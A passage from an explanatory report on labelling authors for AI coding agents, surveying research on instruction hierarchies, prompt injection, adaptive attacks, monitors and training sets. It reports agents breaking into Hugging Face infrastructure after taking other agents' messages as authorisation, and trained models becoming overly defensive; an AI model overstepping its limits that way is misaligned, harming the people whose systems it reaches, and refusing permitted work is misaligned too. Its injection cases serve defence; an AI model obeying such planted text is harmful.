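*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to the command line in November. The software records which files and websites each command reads, stores the resulting label with every file the command changes, and holds back unsafe changes until the user approves them. It cut approval requests per completed task by a factor of 5.8 on office work and 22.5 on a standard set of command-line tasks, compared with a permissive sandbox that requests approval whenever it can't guarantee safety. However, its task completion rate was 8 to 10 percentage points lower. Fewer requests probably make each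 one more useful. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users approve about 93% of the permission requests in its coding agent and pay less attention as the requests pile up.

These systems sometimes label text by repository rather than by author. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* explains that the label-aware version of GitHub's server for agents marks all files and issues from public repositories as untrusted, and those from private ones as trusted. This rule is simple and hard to manipulate, but it gives the owner's comment in the date thread the same label as the stranger's. A project needs GitHub's five levels, or something like them, to tell the two comments apart.

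### Tags with many levels

In the Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy, a system of privilege tags that Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, the model weighs the instructions. A rule at the top of the prompt explains how to settle conflicts. Ordinal tags count from 1, and the instruction with the lowest number takes priority. Scalar tags can use any numbers, so a harness can add an author between 61 and 82 without changing the other tags. The instruction with the highest scalar tag takes priority. The owner's request to keep the function names might get a scalar tag of 90, and the famous engineer's plan 20.

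Zhang and colleagues tested models on 853 tasks. In 427 of them, the model writes a short program under 12 style instructions, many of which conflict. For example, different instructions call for indenting with two spaces, four spaces or tabs. These tasks have up to 12 privilege levels. The other 426 tasks adapt prompts from 46 real agents and have up to seven levels. Privileges are assigned at random, so the model can't guess which instruction should take priority. It passes a task only if it follows every instruction that takes priority, and in the programming tasks the code must also work.

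Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 42.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 39.4%. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 80% is attainable.

The scoring makes these results look worse than they are. According to Johns Hopkins University's *ManyIH-Bench*, the project's website, GPT-5.4 got every style instruction right in 67.9% of the programming tasks. Each task has about six winning instructions. If the model's chance of following each one is the same and independent of the others, that chance is

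0.679^(1/6) ≈ 0.94

A 6% failure rate might be acceptable for indentation, but it would be far too high for the owner's ban on publishing passwords.

Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points when Zhang and colleagues went from six levels without conflicts to 12 levels with up to 11 conflicts. Since they added conflicts along with levels, the extra levels may not have caused the drop.

The format of the tags also matters more than it should. Switching from ordinal to scalar tags cut programming accuracy by about 8 points for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but raised it by 6 for one of the Qwen models. Changing the scalar values by up to 3, without changing their order, altered the outcome of 16% of GPT-5.4's programming tasks. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs. Still, if a harness computes tags from a reputation score, the agent's behaviour could change whenever a score moves from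 71 to 72, so a few fixed levels are safer.

A better reason not to use reputation scores here is that they would turn a good record into a right to command. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a research agent's harness could derive privilege from a publisher's reputation, an author's track record or a citation count, and in their system privilege decides which instruction takes precedence. A harness meant to convey both authority and reliability should attach two labels, one for what the author may direct and one for how often the author has been right.

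### Simpler labels on newer models

Later studies tested newer models with only two or three levels, and most of the models did much better. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.5, a saved note and a later request that depended on it. Each note had two versions with the same claim. In one the user had stated the claim, so the model should act on it. In the other it came only from a tool, an outside text or the assistant, so the model should not. The table gives averages across the models:

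| What the model saw with the claim | Acted when it shouldn't | Acted when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 49% |
| A sentence about the source | 41% | 54% |
| A correct authority label | 6% | 54% |
| Both | 3% | 54% |
| A general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26% | 26% |
| The lowest label of any source in the conversation | 5% | 5% |

The label specifies what the source is allowed to decide, while the sentence about the source leaves the model to infer it. The general warning made the models more cautious but no better at judging when to act. With the lowest label, the models almost never acted, even when they should have.

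Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, compared visible labels with enforced ones in late November, on models that are mostly current. A simulated office assistant read documents over 60 sessions, some of which contained planted instructions or false details, such as a new bank account for a supplier. The table shows how often a planted item later caused a wrong action:

| Model | No defence | Labels shown to the model | Labels enforced by software |
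|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

In all 990 cases where a model could see both a trusted and an untrusted entry and used one of them, it used the trusted one. The failures came when a request required action and only untrusted entries were available. Terra used them in 145 of 214 such cases and Llama in 347 of 349, while Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never did. In the date thread, the owner has commented on function names, so a labelled agent would probably follow the owner on those. But, as in the failures above, no trusted person has commented on the older spreadsheet program, so a model like Terra might well act on what the stranger says about it.

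Even when nobody attacked, enforcement led to a question to the user or a confirmation on about 14% of requests, because the agent needed one exchange before it could act on each genuine fact from outside. Motwani's attacks were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, and the simulated user always knew the right answer, so in practice enforcement will probably protect less and burden users more. The case for enforcement is still strong. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra behaved quite differently even though they come from the same company, so a project that relies on labels alone has to test again whenever it changes its model.

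### Choosing by task

Triage, the sorting of new issues, has to include those from strangers, since the point is to find out what they have reported. GitHub's *Example* recommends a minimum of "unapproved" for triage and describes the triage agent as seeing all incoming content. These statements conflict, because the "unapproved" setting still removes text by people with no history in the project, including the new account in the date thread. A project that wants every bug report sorted needs a minimum of "none".

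By contrast, an agent that builds and publishes a new version needs the code on the main branch and the owner's release instructions, and nothing in a comment thread should change what it ships. A minimum of "merged" therefore filters out very little that it needs, though it doesn't protect against a backdoor that somebody has already merged, as in the xz case. GitHub Next also recommends "merged" for agents that restructure or review code. That suits restructuring, but a review agent at that setting couldn't read an open pull request.

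Fixing a bug falls in between, since the agent needs evidence from strangers and also changes code. The best answer is usually to split the job between two agents. For the date thread, it could go like this:

1. A reading agent sees all five comments. It can attach labels to issues but can't edit code.
2. The reading agent fills in a form about the new account's report: whether the fix is incomplete (yes or no), and which spreadsheet program is affected (a choice from a list of eight).
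3. A coding agent with a minimum of "approved" receives the form and writes its own test for that program. It can send the stranger's script to an isolated machine by its variable name, without reading it.
4. If its own test fails, the coding agent extends the fix and opens a pull request for a maintainer to review.

GitHub's system supports the first step through "safe outputs". The project declares each kind of change the agent may make, and the software blocks the rest. It also keeps passwords and keys away from agents and checks everything they write, according to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026).

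The form is safe to pass on because its answers hold too little information to carry an instruction such as copying the owner's passwords. A yes or no holds one bit, and a choice from eight options holds log₂ 8 = 3 bits. But an answer can still be false. The other agent in the thread claims that the bug is a duplicate. If the form included the question "Is this a duplicate?" and the coding agent closed the thread on a yes, the other agent would get what it wanted without any prompt injection. The coding agent should treat each answer as a claim to test.

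The reading agent can also undo the separation by repeating the stranger's words in a comment to the coding agent. If the comment comes from GitHub's automation account, which counts as a trusted bot, the coding agent's filter could let the words through, as with the release notes that Dependabot quotes. Passing a form directly to the coding agent, with its untrusted label still attached, avoids this.

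### How each method fails, and what the logs show

Some failures leave a clear record and others leave none:

| Failure | What appears in the logs |
|---|---|
| The filter hides a useful report | A filtering event with the author, the tool and the reason, but nothing about the report's value |
| A trusted account posts something harmful | No filtering event, because the text passed |
| The model ignores a label | An action that rests only on low-level text, or extra confirmation requests if software enforces the labels |
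| A merged note takes the lowest label | Repeated questions to the user about the same detail |
| Nobody labelled a data source | Outside text recorded as trusted |
| One untrusted text restricts the whole run | A series of blocked actions after a single read |

GitHub names its filtering events DIFC_FILTERED, and a maintainer can list just the runs that contain them. GitHub Next suggests setting the minimum to "approved" at first, reading what the filter removed, and then adjusting it. The agent, however, receives a shorter list of comments with no sign that anything is missing, so if the owner asks whether anyone still sees the bug, it may confidently answer that nobody does. The harness could prevent this by adding a line such as "four comments withheld", and a stranger could influence the agent only through that count.

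The gateway applies the minimum level to setup steps that run before the agent starts, but it does not apply the lists of blocked and trusted users or the approval labels. If a setup step saves issues to a file for the agent, the file may include text by a blocked contributor, with no filtering event to reveal it. The file may also leave out a newcomer's issue that a maintainer has approved.

When nothing enforces the labels, a model ignoring them is the hardest failure to find, because the software has no rule to report as broken. The harness has to log which texts were in the model's context at each action, along with their levels, and someone has to check the log for actions that only a stranger requested. When the software enforces the labels, the same failure shows up as confirmation requests. In Motwani's runs with no attacker, Llama caused about 10 of these requests per 100 tasks,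 while Gemini and the two Claude models caused none. A jump in the number of requests after a model update would suggest that the new model follows labels less reliably.

When Motwani's software merged the user's answer with an outside note, the answer became untrusted and the model prompted the user for it again. When labels were visible, 80 of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user were about a detail the user had already supplied. Keeping trusted and untrusted notes apart stopped the repeated requests.

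The effect of a missing label depends largely on the system's default. Microsoft's framework treats text from an unlabelled tool as trusted, and Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes the opposite default for agents that work from a picture of the screen. The software starts with the screen masked and uncovers only what it can identify as trusted. If a rule is missing, something useful stays hidden, and somebody will probably notice when the agent gets stuck, whereas a missing label in Microsoft's framework may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

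## Training an agent to use information about authors

Even if a harness labels all five comments in the date thread correctly, the model can still use the labels badly. It might carry out the famous engineer's plan, or dismiss the new account's report even after confirming it with a test. Training can change how a model responds to labels, but developers first have to decide how it should respond.

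### The behaviour to aim for

Training should teach an agent to treat an author's permission, track record and prestige differently. The agent should treat an instruction as binding only if its author has permission to give it. A relevant track record should affect how much the agent believes a claim, until a good test of the claim outweighs that record. Prestige should count only as weak evidence, and only while the author's track record is unknown.

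Let *a*(*x*, *p*, *t*, *f*) be what the agent does with a text *x* whose author has permission *p*, relevant track record *t* and fame *f*. If *t* is known, then for any two levels of fame *f* and *f*′ the agent should satisfy

*a*(*x*, *p*, *t*, *f*) = *a*(*x*, *p*, *t*, *f*′)

Developers can create training data by changing only the label for an author's fame. Removing an authority direction from a model's activations is a less precise way to weaken the effect of fame, because it could also weaken the effects of permission and track record.

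### Training on conflicting instructions

Most training in this area concerns permission and uses the instruction hierarchy. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea in *The Instruction Hierarchy* and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts and put them at different levels of the hierarchy. The model learned to respond as if it had received the whole request in one message. For conflicting instructions, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level one, or to refuse if that was impossible.

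The trained model resisted attacks much better, including some kinds that were not in its training data. It also more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks.

Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction that arrived through browsing or tools as conflicting. A model that learned this perfectly would ignore the new account's request to run a script, but also the owner's comment about function names. This rule is too broad for an agent whose owner has sent it to read a discussion.

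Later methods rely more on reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 7,192 examples and had it reason about which instruction takes priority before answering. In one example, the system message asks for at least eight highlighted sections and the user asks for a meal plan without special formatting. Half the examples contain no conflict. Without them, a model could score well by ignoring the user whenever the two messages differ.

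On a test with conflicts, Qwen3-8B scored 46% when the prompt explained the priority rule and 63% after training. For the newer and larger Qwen3.6-35B, the explanation alone raised the score from 71% to 91%, and training added less than two points. A strong model may therefore need little training to follow a simple two-level rule.

Attackers don't stick to simple conflicts, though. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini against a second model that wrote the conflicting messages. The attacker writes a message, tests it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revises it based on the result, so the attacks get harder as the defender improves. The protected instructions are easy to follow, such as including the word "kiwi" or keeping a PIN secret, so a failure usually means that the model gave priority to the wrong message, and a short program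 can detect it.

After training, the model's average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Paid attackers who could keep revising their messages succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. The model became slightly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

Some of the training examples only look like conflicts. In one, the system message contains a password and says that it isn't confidential, so refusing to reveal it counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these examples out, robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for answering permitted requests fell from 95% to 83%. Training data about authors likewise needs to include harmless messages from strangers, because if every stranger in the data is hostile, a model can get full marks by ignoring strangers.

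### Requests that conflict with nothing

An instruction hierarchy overrides a lower-level instruction only when it conflicts with a higher-level one. In the date thread, "run the attached script" contradicts nothing the owner wrote, so under a literal reading the agent should run it. Kariyappa and Suh also count an action as a conflict if it goes beyond what higher-level people have authorised. This version fits the target much better, because a stranger's request then needs permission even if nothing forbids it.

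During a recent evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa et al., 2026), some of the agents had mistaken messages from other agents for authorisation to override their security rules.

Chen and colleagues distinguish goals, such as summarising a paper, from constraints, such as using exactly three bullet points. They found that the training sets from OpenAI and Nvidia contained no conflicts between two goals, so they built 9,544 such conflicts. In one, the system instruction is to put the user's message inside tags, and the user's instruction is to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The model should put the user's message inside tags without following it.

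The researchers trained two small models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt and makes the preferred one relatively more likely. To measure the effect, they divided each model's score on tasks with a conflict by its score on the same tasks without one. This ratio rose by 34 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19 for Gemma4-12B.

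One of their examples closely resembles the new account's script. Qwen3.5-9B had to analyse a repository whose README contained a command to run an installer. Before training, the model tried to run it. After training, it summarised the repository and asked the user whether to run the installer. But in a few categories the ratio went above 100%. The model did better with a conflict than without one, which is a sign that it had become too defensive. Chen and colleagues also didn't test attackers who adapt to the trained model.

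These methods mostly train on a few fixed roles, but a project may need a separate level for each kind of author. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a reported score of over 99% for GPT-5.4 on tests with two levels, far above its result on the much stricter test with up to 12 privilege tags. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to five levels. In 2,000 of its examples, GPT-4o splits a single request across the levels so that the trained model learns to accept lower-level instructions that only add detail.

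### Finding the step that failed

A reward for the final answer can't distinguish an agent that overlooked the owner's comment from one that read it and chose the engineer's plan anyway. Kariyappa and Suh therefore examined the reasoning that models write before answering, and sorted failures by the earliest step that went wrong:

- **Identification:** the model misses or misstates a relevant instruction.
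- **Conflict resolution:** the model finds the instructions but ranks them wrongly.
- **Realisation:** the model ranks them correctly, then gives an answer that breaks its own decision.

They also put zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the conflicting messages. Failures generally became more common as the distance grew. On formatting rules, Qwen3.6-35B mostly ranked the instructions wrongly when they were close together, and overlooked the earlier one more often when they were far apart. On safety tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed at realisation. In one such failure, a model noted that it mustn't reveal a code word, then included the word in pseudocode describing its instructions. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) cites a related result where a model could identify a forged claim of authority but, in some configurations, still make the requested tool call.

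Fixing each failure requires different training data. A model trained only on threads with five comments may never learn to find an owner's decision 200 comments back. A model can also reason correctly and then act wrongly, so the reward should depend on what it did to the code.

Kariyappa and Suh also tried fixes that need no training. They told Gemma-4-31B to respond only in English and later asked it to rewrite a reply in French. It stuck to English 62% of the time when one exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. When they asked it whether the request conflicted with an earlier instruction, it almost always answered correctly.

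Two monitors use this ability, both running on the same model as the agent. An input monitor checks for conflicts as the model starts its answer and, if necessary, restarts the answer with a warning. An output monitor checks the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if the draft breaks a rule.

| | Input monitor | Output monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Extra response time when nothing conflicts | 17% | 48% |
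| Can catch realisation failures | No | Yes |
| Fewer successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by an adaptive attacker | 45% | 30% |

The output monitor reduced failures on formatting rules by 81% to 99% in three models. The input monitor detected nearly all the adaptive attacks that still succeeded, so the weak point was the model's response to the warning. For an action as risky as running a stranger's script, the harness should block the action when the monitor detects a conflict, instead of only warning the model.

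### Learning whom to trust from past answers

An instruction hierarchy doesn't help an agent judge whether the regular contributor is usually right about dates. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, trained models to judge this kind of reliability from earlier answers. The agent sees five earlier questions with the answers that other agents, called peers, gave. It then gets a new question and the peers' new answers. Nobody tells it which earlier answers were right, so it has to work out each peer's record itself.

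The researchers first trained the models with one peer who was always right and one who was always wrong, and rewarded only a correct final answer. To test whether the models had learned to use the peers' history, they swapped the peers' reliability on the last question. A model that relied on past performance should have done much worse. But when the peers explained their reasoning, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on maths problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, because it had mostly learned to judge the current answers. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7%.

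Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer. In the second, it sees the profiles, the new question and the new answers, but not the history. Training adds a reward of 1 if the model names the most reliable peer at the end of the first stage.

Without the split, the same reward reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on maths from 73% to 62% when peers gave answers without reasoning. The model could see the current answers while naming the reliable peer, so it learned to earn the reward from clues in those answers and neglected the history.

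The main result is that a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can beat one with 30 billion. On general knowledge questions where three of the four peers argued persuasively for wrong answers, the 4B model scored 90% with peer profiles and the 30B model 81% without any history. This comparison has three weaknesses:

- The 4B model won only five of eight such comparisons. The test sets had 90 and 40 questions, so a gap of 2.5 points on the smaller one is a single question.
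- The 30B model had less information. With peer profiles, it beat the 4B model in all eight comparisons, even without extra training.
- The 4B model also scored 90% on this test with profiles but no reinforcement learning. Across the eight comparisons, training improved its score in four, lowered it in three and made no difference in one.

Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from separating the two stages, which a harness can do without training the model further. Training helped most on the harder science questions. For an open source project, the first stage could be even easier, because the harness can supply the actual outcomes of earlier fixes.

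### When a reliable author turns out to be wrong

The method works less well when a reliable peer suddenly gives a wrong answer. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on the general knowledge questions fell from 97% to 47%, below the 86% it scored with no peers. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell only from 86% to 81%, apparently because it checked the peer's answer more carefully.

Zhou and colleagues see the drop as evidence that the models use the profiles. That's true, but this reliance would help someone who builds up a good reputation in order to exploit it. Gemini also relied too much on the peer. A peer with five right answers out of five gets a beta score of 6/7, or 0.86, which is about Gemini's own accuracy. Gemini therefore had no strong reason to prefer the peer's answer when the two disagreed.

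Giving the model its own reasoning about the question alongside the peers' answers helps somewhat. When all the peers were wrong on the science questions, this raised Gemini's accuracy from 35% to 55%, still far below the 90% it reached alone.

The data may have encouraged too much trust. In the version with persuasive wrong answers, one peer was always right, in the history and on the new question, so blindly following that peer always gave the right answer. A training set for the date thread should include many cases in which an author with an excellent record is wrong and a test shows it.

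### A preference for familiar sources

Training can also lead an agent to give weight to a name when nobody intended it to. Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Source Preference in the Wild*, using twelve models as search agents. The agents received 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers, searched the live web, and chose which results to show the user. The sources were websites rather than people, but a website's name works much like an author label.

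A popular website might have better results, so Song and colleagues compared results from different sites that met exactly the same requirements. They used a separate model to check the requirements, without showing it the sites' names. They also showed every list in all its rotations, so that each result appeared once in each position.

They then gave every source a rating *b*, with 0 for an average source. In a comparison with an average source, the agent might choose only this source's result, choose only the other, or treat both alike. The model assigns these outcomes probabilities proportional to *e*ᵇ, 1 and *ν e*ᵇᐟ², where *ν* reflects how common ties are. The preference score is the difference between the first two probabilities:

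*τ* = (*e*ᵇ − 1) / (*e*ᵇ + 1 + *ν e*ᵇᐟ²)

A score of 0.10 means that the agent chooses this source's results 10 percentage points more often than an average source's.

All twelve models preferred some sources and avoided others. For the four most common sources in each domain, 110 of the 144 scores differed significantly from zero, and the models mostly agreed on the direction. All twelve preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, and six avoided Expedia.

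These preferences often outweighed quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met one requirement more than the other and the agent chose exactly one of the two. The median rates were:

| Source of the less suitable result | Source of the better result | Agent chose the less suitable one |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

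The 68% covers only pairs where the agent chose exactly one of the two results, so it isn't the share of all requests that went wrong. But if sources had no influence, the top and bottom rows would be about the same.

The name itself caused part of this. In an author swap test, Song and colleagues swapped the web addresses of two equally suitable results and left the rest unchanged. GPT-5.6-Luna chose the same product 27 percentage points more often when it had a preferred shop's address, and Llama-4-Maverick chose it 65 points more often. For research papers, the effect ranged from 9 to 21 points across the models.

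Agents also used names to fill in missing facts. In one case, a request set a price limit but neither result showed a price, and the agent chose the Walmart product because it assumed Walmart would be cheaper. Adding the same price to both products weakened the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. Telling the models that the address had nothing to do with price made almost no difference.

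### How correct training labels create a shortcut

Song and colleagues then showed that a model can learn such a preference from data in which every label is correct. They used DPO to train three small models to choose the better of two products. DPO minimises

*loss* = −log σ( *k* [ log( π(*y*⁺) / π₀(*y*⁺) ) − log( π(*y*⁻) / π₀(*y*⁻) ) ] )

Here *y*⁺ is the preferred answer, *y*⁻ the rejected one, π the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the original model. The constant *k* controls how strongly training reacts to the difference, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls whenever the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, whether the model relies on the product description or the shop's name.

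The shops had invented names, such as Kelto and Varnis. The better product was always the preferred answer, but the share of pairs in which it came from Kelto varied. Afterwards, the models chose between products that met the same requirements. The Amazon row shows the same experiment with Amazon against eBay, Etsy or AliExpress:

| Source | Before training | Better product in 50% of pairs | In 80% | In 20% |
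|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented shop | About 50% | 49–51% | 70–75% | 25–29% |
| Amazon | 54–63% | 50–52% | 78–83% | 18–25% |

So balanced pairs prevented a new preference and almost removed an existing one. This experiment doesn't fully explain the live searches, though. Choosing Kelto doesn't harm the user when the products are equally good, and Song and colleagues didn't test whether the trained models would choose a worse product from Kelto. They also tested each model only on the shops it had trained on, so balancing the pairs for Amazon might not reduce a preference for Booking.com.

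Data from real projects would be badly unbalanced, because maintainers tend to have permission, good track records and many followers together. A model trained on it to prefer the better comment could learn to prefer famous people, even if every judgement in the data were right. But if developers balanced the data across all these traits, they would also teach the model to ignore track records. A training set therefore needs one part where a test shows which comment is better and another where the track record is the best evidence available.

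### A training set from the date thread

Suppose the owner tells the agent to fix a date bug and to follow maintainers' decisions about function names. The thread contains this comment: "Files from the older program still give the wrong date. Rename parse_date to read_date." The comment contains a claim that the agent can test and an instruction that the agent needs permission to follow.

The training set varies four things independently: whether the comment's author is a maintainer, whether they have a good record on date code or none, whether they are famous, and whether their claim is right. This gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the same thread. Developers make the claim true or false by changing the code in the repository, so the comment's wording stays the same and the agent can't use writing style to tell whether the claim is right.

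| Maintainer? | Claim | Desired response |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right | Fix the dates and rename the function |
| Yes | Wrong | Rename the function, leave the date code alone and report the test result |
| No | Right | Fix the dates, keep the name and pass the suggestion on to the owner |
| No | Wrong | Change nothing and report the test result |

Each row covers four versions, in which the author either has a good record or doesn't, and is either famous or not. The desired response is the same in all four. The agent earns one point for correct date code and one for giving the function the right name. A program can check both, as in the training by Guo and colleagues.

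The crossing makes shortcuts unprofitable. The next table compares it with data in which fame, record, permission and correctness each agree with one another 80% of the time:

| Strategy | Average points, crossed data | Average points, 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Believe and obey famous authors | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Believe and obey authors with good records | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Believe and obey maintainers | 1.5 | 1.8 |
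| Ignore every comment | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Test claims and obey maintainers on names | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With 80% agreement, a model that always sides with maintainers loses only a tenth of the possible points and never has to run a test.

The other part of the training set uses reports the agent can't test, such as a crash on a customer's machine with a file the author can't share. The agent states a probability *q* that the report is right. The author's record now has to predict whether a report is right, so developers make 90% of reports right when the author has a good record on date code, and 10% when the author has no record or has only corrected documentation. Permission and fame still vary independently of whether the report is right.

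If *y* is 1 for a report that is right and 0 for one that is wrong, a suitable reward is

1 − (*q* − *y*)²

If a share *s* of such reports is right, the model earns the highest average reward when its estimate *q* equals *s*. Any other estimate lowers the average reward by (*q* − *s*)². Raising the estimate from 0.8 to 0.9 for a famous author, when the true figure is 0.8, would therefore lower the average reward by only about 0.01, which is a weak deterrent. Developers can add a stronger one by giving the model the same report under a famous and an unknown name and subtracting the difference between its two estimates from the reward. The same 0.1 increase for a famous author then reduces the reward by another 0.1.

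Some situations need examples of their own, each worth one point:

| Case | Desired response | The agent earns the point if |
|---|---|---|
| A new account starts its comment with "[owner]" | Rely on the harness's label | The function keeps its name |
| Another agent writes that the owner has approved the new name | Treat this as an unconfirmed report | It asks the owner before renaming |
| The owner's account asks for the project's passwords to be published | Stop and check through another channel | It publishes nothing and asks |
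| A stranger asks the agent to try an attached sample file | Test the file on an isolated machine | The test uses the file and nothing else can reach it |

The last case discourages the agent from refusing everything that strangers suggest.

Making the 16 versions for each of 300 bugs gives 4,800 examples, about as many as the 5,000 pairs in each of Song and colleagues' training runs. The comment should appear at different places in the thread, sometimes far from the owner's instructions, and the authors should have many different names. Developers should also mix in ordinary coding tasks to preserve the model's other skills.

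Many of the 16 versions are unusual. In one, for example, a famous maintainer with no record on date code is wrong about the bug. This probably isn't a serious problem, since training on the odd text-processing conflicts that Chen and colleagues wrote improved their models on realistic tasks. A bigger worry is that the model will learn to ignore fame only when a label gives a follower count, and will still defer to an engineer whose fame is reflected in its original training data. Developers can reduce this risk by adding real famous names to the new training data, but they can't include every famous name from the original data.

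## The cost of shutting out newcomers

Even a well-trained agent can test a newcomer's claim only if the claim reaches it. Many projects now use filters, vouching and limits on pull requests that mostly affect people without a record. Distrusting newcomers may be unjust to the honest ones, and it can make a project lose work and people it needs. It is still often reasonable, since anyone with a bad record can come back under a new name.

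### Why newcomers pay dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how well strangers can cooperate when changing names is free. They model a community as a game with many rounds. In each round, players meet in random pairs, and each player either cooperates or cheats. A player earns:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
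| Player cheats | 2 | 0 |

Players can see everything done under their partner's current name. After each round, a share *α* of the players leave and the same number of new ones arrive.

If names are permanent, one rule keeps nearly everyone cooperating. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the previous round, and they cheat anyone who broke it. A player who breaks the rule gains 1 point now and loses 2 points in the next round. The punishment lasts only one round, so mistakes do little damage.

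If players can change names for free, a cheater can take a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer. The community could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

The community can still deter cheating by making a new name worth less than an old one. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them with probability *q*. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. In a large community where mistakes are rare, we can work out how high *q* has to be. A player who cheats gains 1 point and is still in the game next round with probability 1 − *α*, now as a newcomer. If the next partner is an established player, the new name costs 2*q* points on average. If the next partner is another newcomer, it costs *q* points, because the player can no longer collect dues. Cheating doesn't pay if

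(1 − *α*) [ 2*q*(1 − *α*) + *qα* ] ≥ 1, which means *q* ≥ 1 / ((1 − *α*)(2 − *α*))

If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time, and the community loses about 5% of the points it could have earned. If a quarter leave, it loses about 14%. In general, the fraction lost is *α*/(2 − *α*), where *α* is the fraction of players who leave each round.

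Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable convention does much better in a large community where people sometimes make mistakes. Established players must be better off than newcomers by enough to stop people from cheating and starting again as newcomers. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer value from newcomers to established players. By this logic, making newcomers wait a month is a poor kind of dues, because nobody gains from it. Asking them to reproduce an open bug also takes up their time, but the project benefits.

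The model covers honesty but not skill. An honest newcomer can still send bad code, so a project would need to check first contributions even if nobody could change names. The basic model also assumes that new players keep arriving however badly the community treats them. Volunteers can go elsewhere, so the real loss from dues is probably higher than 5%.

### What an unreplaceable identity would change

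An entry fee could replace the dues, but it would burden poor people more than rich ones. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters 100 times more to poor players than to rich ones. To deter a rich player from cheating, the fee has to outweigh the 1 point the player gains by it. The same fee would take more than 100 points from a poor player, who can expect to earn only about 10 in the whole game.

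Friedman and Resnick prefer what they call once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. A trusted organisation gives each person at most one per community. People may still use ordinary names, but others treat those names with suspicion.

The organisation doesn't have to know who uses which name. Friedman and Resnick compare the method to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant puts a letter with the new name in the envelope and signs the outside. The organisation checks that this person hasn't applied before, then signs the sealed envelope. The carbon paper copies the organisation's signature onto the letter. Encryption can do the same with computer files.

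With these permanent names, the community can return to the simple rule and trust newcomers from the start. The personhood credentials described earlier would serve a similar purpose. They would help less in open source, because a permanent name stops people from shedding a bad record but doesn't show whether a first contribution is any good. Beginners would also find it harder to escape an early mistake, so a project using permanent names should give old failures less weight over time.

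### New editors on Wikipedia

Wikipedia had its own surge in contributions twenty years ago. The number of active editors on the English edition grew to 56,400 in March 2007 and then began to fall. While the number was growing, volunteers built bots and other tools that made it faster to reject bad edits.

Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, examined whether newcomers had got worse or Wikipedia had started treating them worse. They sampled 100 new editors from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Raters who couldn't see the dates judged whether each person's first edits were at least in good faith. The share acting in good faith stayed fairly steady from 2006, at around 80%, but what happened to them changed:

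| Good-faith newcomers | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an edit reverted in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Were still editing at least two months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

Good-faith newcomers were less likely to stay if a person or bot reverted their edits, and less likely still if the revert was made with one of the new tools. The sample included few reverts made with these tools, so their extra effect could be anything from almost none to nearly everyone leaving.

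Some tools also left newcomers without replies. Wikipedia editors customarily discuss a reverted edit on the article's talk page. When newcomers did this, editors who had reverted them by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010, while users of Huggle, a tool for judging edits as fast as possible, replied only 7%. Newcomers also tried to start 2,250 discussions with bots, and none of the major bots could reply.

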